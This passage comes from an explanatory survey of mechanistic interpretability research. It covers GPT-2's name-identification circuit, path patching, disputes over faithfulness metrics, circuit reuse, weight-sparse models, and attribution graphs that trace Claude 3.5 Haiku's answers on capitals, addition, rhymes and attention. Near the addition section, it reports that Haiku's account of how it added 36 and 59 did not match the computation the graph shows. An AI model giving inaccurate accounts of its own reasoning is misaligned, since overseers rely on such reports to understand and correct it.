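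They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject's name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

### From the repeated name to "Mary"

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other. The heads do something similar:

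| Heads | Work at | Attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Mark "John" as a repeat |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Mark "John" as a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | Turn later heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |

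The S in "S-inhibition heads" stands for subject. The induction heads find the earlier "John" in the usual way, but the circuit uses their output to tell that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before, rather than to predict "went". The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence through value composition. There it changes the name movers' queries, so they attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

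The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from the word "John" or away from its position. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. These are the resulting margins in favour of the right name:

| Signal about the word | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
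| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the word signal alone only halves the margin. The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because outputs from sentences with a longer opening worked just as well.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model is wrong.

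### Path patching

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it, so ordinary activation patching can't show which route matters. Path patching isolates the route from one head to a chosen receiver. To test whether an S-inhibition head affects the name movers' queries, for example, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and saved all activations.
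2. They ran the original sentence again with the S-inhibition head's output taken from the second sentence and all other heads' outputs held at their original values. They recorded the queries that the name movers computed.
3. They ran the original sentence once more, replaced only those queries, and measured the margin between the names.

Since the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the change can reach the name movers only directly or through feed-forward layers.

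Wang and colleagues started from the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in the last three layers had the largest positive direct effect on the logits. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers applied the heads' OV circuits to many names, the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

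They then found four heads that strongly affected the name movers' queries, and four more that affected the values of those heads. Of the second four, two were duplicate-token heads and two were induction heads. The induction heads depended on previous-token heads through their keys, and no head had a significant effect through their queries. So on this task GPT-2 small seems to use standard induction rather than the position-based version that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2.

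### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like weak name movers. The other four were more varied, and two of them copied both names equally. The negative name movers also adjusted, and one began to favour the right name.

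Wang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this robustness comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

### Three tests of a circuit

Backup heads make it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. Let F(C) be the average margin when the heads in circuit C run normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average over three-name sentences from the same template. Let M be the whole model. Wang and colleagues set three tests:

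- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The circuit fell short by 0.46, so it reproduced 87% of the model's margin.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where "\ K" means with K removed. Suppose a model has two circuits that do the same job, and C contains only one. C is faithful, but if K is that whole circuit, nothing remains in C while the model still works.
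- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. In other words, v should matter once certain other heads are gone.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original size. The researchers couldn't check completeness fully because there were too many possible sets K. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full margin. The sets that gave these large differences mixed several kinds of head with no obvious pattern, so the circuit is missing something that the researchers couldn't identify.

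A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a margin within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full circuit, but tests that removed random sets of heads showed that it was less complete. The effects of the omitted heads partly cancel out, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness without them.

The tests also leave every feed-forward layer running. Removing any single layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route the names, but not what the feed-forward layers contribute.

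Knowing the circuit did suggest a way to cause errors. If the model relies on repetition, mentioning Mary twice should make it less accurate. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift cut the margin to 1.23, and the model ranked the subject higher in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the model did so in only 0.4% of cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

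### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of circuits would be almost as hard to understand as the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name task with a question about coloured objects. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. Each prompt also contained one solved example.

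The researchers used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task. They first found that the larger model used the same circuit for the name task as the smaller one, with small differences. They then selected the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads selected for either task, 25 were selected for both. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads find a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer.

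The circuits differ mainly between those steps, where the colour task uses three "content gatherer" heads in place of three inhibition heads and a negative mover. The content gatherers bring the words "color" and "pencil" to the final position. Blocking their attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers had no such effect. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much, since an earlier study of GPT-2 small found a very different circuit for choosing a year later than a given one.

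Without intervention, GPT-2 medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

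The researchers had to tell the model which colours were wrong, so this isn't a way to improve its answers. But it shows that later heads can use the inhibition signal in a task where the model normally fails to supply a useful one. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about the question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use it.

### Across training and model size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the name circuit in Pythia models. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads changed roles as training continued to 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's performance stayed stable as other heads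 took its place.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the method stayed the same. They measured three links at successive checkpoints: from the name movers and copy-suppression heads to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to those heads, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the sending heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same receiver. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the link to the output. They remained stable once the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

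Some details varied between models. The larger Pythia models had duplicate-token heads in their circuits, but Pythia-160M did not. Heads that lower the logits of earlier words hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mainly lowered the logit of the repeated name. Larger models also tended to have more components in their circuits.

The evidence suggests that the circuit's overall structure is more stable than its individual components. It comes from one family of models and a task that even small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues think circuits for harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, might behave differently.

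### What the task itself needs

Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two attention heads on a symbolic version of this task. The model shows that the task doesn't strictly require a separate inhibition stage, previous-token heads, induction heads, backup heads or feed-forward layers. The model does need some way to lower the repeated name's score and some way to copy the other name.

However, Adhikari's task is much easier than GPT-2's. Every sequence has the same six positions, so the model never has to find the names among other words or work out that a name should come next. Training also covered all 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model can handle new ones.

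Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a single task requires because their parts serve many tasks. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 medium uses the same mover heads for names and colours. GPT-2 may have solved the name task mostly with heads it had already developed for other purposes. But the comparison changes the architecture, training data and variety of sentences at once. Some of GPT-2's extra stages may be needed to handle sentences of different lengths and structures, and Adhikari leaves open when two heads would stop being enough.

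Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, from its values by 93% and from its keys by 27%. These figures suggest that the main route is through queries and values, although the abstract lists queries and keys. GPT-2's circuit also uses value composition to reach the S-inhibition heads and query composition to reach the name movers. This part of its design may therefore suit the task itself, at least in models with more than one layer.

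### Different circuits for different prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the names in either order. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, splits a head's QK circuit into pairs of directions. With x_d as the vector at the attending position and x_s as the one at the attended position, the attention score is

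score = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s),

where u_k and v_k are the two directions in a pair and σ_k is its strength. Each vector is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score also splits into the contributions of individual components along individual directions. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals. ACC++ removes the most important signals until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote them. This takes only one normal run of the model and no second prompt.

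In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. One of GPT-2 small's name movers was active in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal whose automated description is "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the signals reflected more general cues about sentence structure.

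Franco and colleagues also tested the multilingual model mGPT in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The languages shared many components, but the signals between those components often differed. Circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Languages with a closer common ancestry had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between ancestral distance and circuit distance. Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive, since it comes from only six pairs of languages.

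The labels need similar caution because one language model writes them and another judges them. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals had a description that matched their strongest examples better than random text, but in Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. The method also can't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

These results complicate the case for reuse, because two tasks can share a head but use it differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites another study in which the name circuit kept its parts but gained input connections when the prompts changed. The paper warns against assuming, without testing, that a circuit will or won't carry over to a new setting.

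### When the test changes the score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% depends on how they tested the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with several reasonable variations:

- Cutting individual connections outside the circuit, instead of replacing whole heads, gave substantially higher scores. With the circuit's token positions specified, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit.
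- Using activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average gave lower scores.
- Ignoring the positions at which each head is supposed to work also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences gave higher scores.

A circuit's percentage score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the margins first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions. The circuit also scored higher when the correct name came second, perhaps because GPT-2 uses different signals for the two name orders.

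Different ablations test different things, which partly answers this criticism. Replacing a head's output with an average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to account for which name. Replacing it with zero removes that information too, so the circuit also has to account for why the model outputs a name at all. In a small transformer compiled from a known program, Miller and colleagues showed that one connection belonged to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not when they substituted activations from another input, because the connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input.

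They therefore recommend choosing an ablation that matches the claim and describing it precisely. This settles some of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why a circuit would match the model on average but fail on many individual prompts.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code. They forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

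They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data, and removing the smaller circuits badly damaged performance.

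The circuit for quotation marks needs only two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark and the other distinguishes single from double. The head uses the first neuron as its key to find the opening mark and the second as its value to copy the right type.

A more demanding test used a circuit for closing lists to predict a mistake. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a later head uses the average to determine whether the model closes one list or two. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

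Making the weights sparser worsens the predictions of a model of fixed total size. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer, but they describe this work as preliminary.

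A small circuit may also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the models compute. Gao and colleagues had written that average ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, the stricter method that Redwood Research applied to induction heads.

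### Explanations from narrow prompts

Researchers found each of these circuits using a particular kind of prompt. In the exchange with Shlegeris about one-layer models, Olah warned that such explanations may fail on other text. Olah had once studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and had found clear patterns. But on the full range of training text, the same components did other things, often as their main function. If a model represents many features with the same components, a narrow set of prompts can leave most of those features undetected.

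A researcher at Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did their work, largely accepted the concern. After skimming thousands of passages of web text, they thought that sentences exactly like the test prompts were not central to what GPT-2 learns. They were therefore unsure whether studying such sentences in GPT-2 was more useful than training a small model on the task. Olah leaned towards the small model because researchers can study it on everything it was trained to do, though it may teach them less about large models. Adhikari's experiment shares this advantage and this limitation.

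Some heads do keep their roles on other text. Wang and colleagues confirmed that their induction heads match and copy on random tokens, and Merullo and colleagues found that the mover heads are also used in a different task. But Tigges and colleagues point out that nobody had characterised what name movers do across all text. In the misleading sentences, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

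A more direct reply is to start from the whole range of text instead of a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one feed-forward weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the removal mattered. They then tested the rule by keeping the weight only where the rule applied, which had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect. Keeping the weight only where the rule didn't apply had to preserve at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on text that the language model hadn't seen.

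In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in the ordinary model Pythia-70M. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in sparse models passed. Most non-zero weights still have no reliable rule, and the rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

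## Tracing multi-step answers through large models

Franco and colleagues could trace signals back through attention heads, but not through the feed-forward layers, which supply many of the facts that a multi-step answer depends on. An attribution graph is a diagram that traces one answer through both, showing which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic introduced these graphs in March 2025 in two companion papers, one on the method and one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model released in October 2024.

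### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A feature found by a sparse autoencoder typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that this makes it hard to follow one feature's effect on another through a feed-forward layer. Their transcoder is a wider layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output with only a few units active at a time. Each unit serves as a feature.

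Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, then

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l) and ŷ_l = Σ_(k≤l) W_dec,k→l a_k.

Here a_l holds the activations of the features in layer l, and ŷ_l is the imitation of the layer's real output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between the real and imitated outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 are active on each token.

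Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. Errors in early layers affect later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study.

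### Building a graph for one prompt

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, save its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold them fixed.
2. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the part of the feed-forward output that the transcoder missed. The replacement now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of every later feature and to the logits.
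4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Group features that play similar roles, and label them from the texts that activate them.
6. Change these features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 3 relies on the same fact as Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment with frozen attention: once the attention patterns are fixed, everything between two features is linear. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

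A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t,

where a_s is the activation of s. To get w_s→t, the researchers follow what s writes along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads, and measure how much of it arrives in the direction that t reads. These effects add up to the target's input. Suppose a "Texas" feature with a threshold of 2 receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error term. Its input is 3.5, so it is active. Without "Dallas" the input would be 0.5, and the feature would be off.

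For step 4, the researchers need each feature's total influence along all routes. They take the absolute values of the effects and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where each power of A covers routes that are one connection longer. If "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", that route counts for 0.3. A direct connection of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "Austin" would raise the total to 0.4. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, which is why step 5 is necessary.

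Step 6 matters because the corrected replacement could reach the same output as the model by different means. The test is less strict than it sounds, though, because the researchers keep attention patterns fixed, usually change a whole group of features at once, and choose the range of layers where the change has the most effect. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on features within that range. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

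### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing one group at a time:

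| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Swapping them in for the "Texas" features gives the best evidence for an intermediate step, because the answer changes to the capital of the inserted state even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. Swapping in features for a place that isn't a US state sometimes required stronger activations, possibly because those features fit less well into the rest of the circuit.

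The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" features that bypass the state, as if the model had learned that the two cities go together. The swap shows that the route through the state can outweigh this shortcut, but not how much each route contributes to the normal answer. Suppressing "Dallas" doesn't reveal this either, because it weakens both routes.

The choice of transcoder may also affect how direct a route looks. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read but can hide real steps. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn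 Unfaithful Circuits*, a transcoder trained on a toy model with a known circuit rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step routes. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and doesn't show that the Dallas shortcut is false, but a direct connection in a cross-layer transcoder's graph is weak evidence on its own that the model takes a direct route.

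### The same question without a transcoder

Arora and colleagues trace circuits through a model's own neurons, which avoids reconstruction errors. They run the model normally and make it linear only to calculate which neurons mattered. To do this, they freeze attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear response. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the output.

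Gated neurons need a further rule because their activation is a product of two terms. If the terms are 3 and 4, the usual calculation credits each with the whole product, 12, for a total of 24. Arora and colleagues halve each credit, so the total is 12.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

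Finding the same steps in a different model with different units makes it less likely that the steps are a product of Anthropic's transcoder. But the researchers knew which groups to look for and chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand, so the result doesn't show that these steps are the whole circuit. *ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers, automates the manual part with a system that groups neurons by their attribution patterns and writes a description of each group.

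### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku also uses parallel routes when it adds two-digit numbers. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another route finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers.

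To test whether the routes are separate, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6. This weakened the last-digit route but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. However, suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened that route and left the last digit unchanged.

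The step that combines 6 and 9 is necessary for the same reason that a sum of skip-trigrams can't compute exclusive-or. A feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If I(x, y) is the input for x + y, then

I(1, 4) + I(2, 3) = I(1, 3) + I(2, 4).

A feature that was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it couldn't detect sums of 5 in general. The model first needs features for particular combinations, which work like entries in an addition table.

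At least one entry in this table does the same addition in ordinary text, although Olah had warned that components found on arithmetic prompts may do other things elsewhere. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 plus 9 is active when the model predicts that volume 36 appeared in 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the calculation is again 36 + 59. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

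When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer contained the same parallel routes as before, so this explanation didn't match the calculation.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" are already active at the line break, before Haiku starts the second line, rather than becoming active only at the end of that line.

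Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues also tried suppressing both words and activating "green" at each token in turn, and this affected the last word only at the line break. The planned word also influences the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate comparison features, which promote "like".

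In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Without intervening, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some features.

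Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar behaviour in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their two conditions for planning require more than being able to predict a later word from the activations. A representation of a word must cause the model to produce that word later, and must also cause it to write something beforehand that leads up to the word.

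The simplest test was choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" reliably, and the smallest two always chose "a". In the models that sometimes succeeded, suppressing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying these features by five corrected many failures. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the features for "accountant" act largely through later features that promote "an".

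For rhymes, the second condition mostly failed. The researchers suppressed features for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated features for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. The researchers also removed the last word of each new line and had the model complete it, still steering towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce that rhyme than after the original line, so the wording of the new lines had changed without leading up to their new endings. These models are smaller than Haiku, and the experiment changed sounds instead of whole words, so it doesn't contradict the Haiku result. It shows that a model can rhyme without Haiku's kind of planning.

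### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are among these successes, but their graphs still capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For one deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

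The graphs also show only active features. If a model gives a wrong answer because something switched off a feature for "can't answer", that feature won't appear unless the researchers already suspect its role and add it. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

In the 18-layer model, the graphs' predictions of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Perturbing both the original model and its corrected replacement produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the changes diverged further with each layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

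Goodfire tested the method on an already known circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year so that it falls after 1711. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. The replacement model built with it matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time.

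The transcoder's most influential features tended to activate just before larger numbers in ordinary text, but several of them hardly depended on the starting year. One promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30. The transcoder may have split one general comparison into many narrow cases. Goodfire selected the features using only the 1711 prompt, which could also make narrow features look more important than they are.

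### Why a head looked where it did

Freezing attention hides why heads attend to a particular earlier token, which is the key step in induction. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the output, without showing why any head attended to it. Elhage and colleagues could already explain this attention in a two-layer model.

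Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. If feature i has direction f_i and activation a_i at the attending position, and feature j has direction g_j and activation b_j at the attended position, then

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms for biases and errors.

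The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph by multiplying its attention by the effect of its OV circuit. With transcoders alone, this would be impractical because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer to prevent chains of heads across layers from contributing to a connection, though several heads in the same layer still can. The drawback is that connections through feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

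In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as a previous-token head would. But these heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because it is a title followed by a first name. At the second "Aunt", another group attends to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers reversed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. The researchers had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. This suggests that backup heads were compensating, as they do in GPT-2's name circuit.

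Some heads check whether two things fit together. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that "concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the features matched, while "discordance heads" responded to mismatches such as "red". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. The same heads also seemed to distinguish the true statement 18 + 5 = 23 from the false one 18 + 6 = 23. The eigenvalues of their QK circuits were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads, much as positive eigenvalues in the two-layer model indicated matching tokens.

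This method still explains attention scores but not how they compare with one another. A head may attend to a token only because every other token scored lower, and the researchers have to look for such cases by hand.

Other work makes attention easier to trace in open models. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, builds "complete replacement models", which replace the attention layers as well as the feed-forward ones. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides these for Qwen3-1.7B. Sparse attention units appear as nodes in the graph, each with a list of the query and key features that made it attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, including some for categories of meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for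 seeing what an attention head does across the full range of text, which helps researchers check whether the role it plays on one prompt is its usual one.

Researchers have also extended the graphs to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes graphs that show only what changed when further training turned a base model into a reasoning model.

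### Familiar parts and one new behaviour

Simple circuits other than induction also reappear in Haiku. Some first-layer features affect the output directly, like the bigram predictions of a model with no layers. For instance, an equals sign makes simple numbers more likely, whatever the sum. Many late features lower the logit of the token about to come next, including one for "Austin" in the Dallas prompt. They resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2, and their purpose is equally unclear.

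Haiku also has features for relations such as "opposite of", which Lindsey and colleagues compare to function vectors. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question each time, though they had to set the new features to six times their normal activation. Separate features track the language, and swapping those changes only the language of the answer. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors, by contrast, often carried over the language of the prompts they came from.

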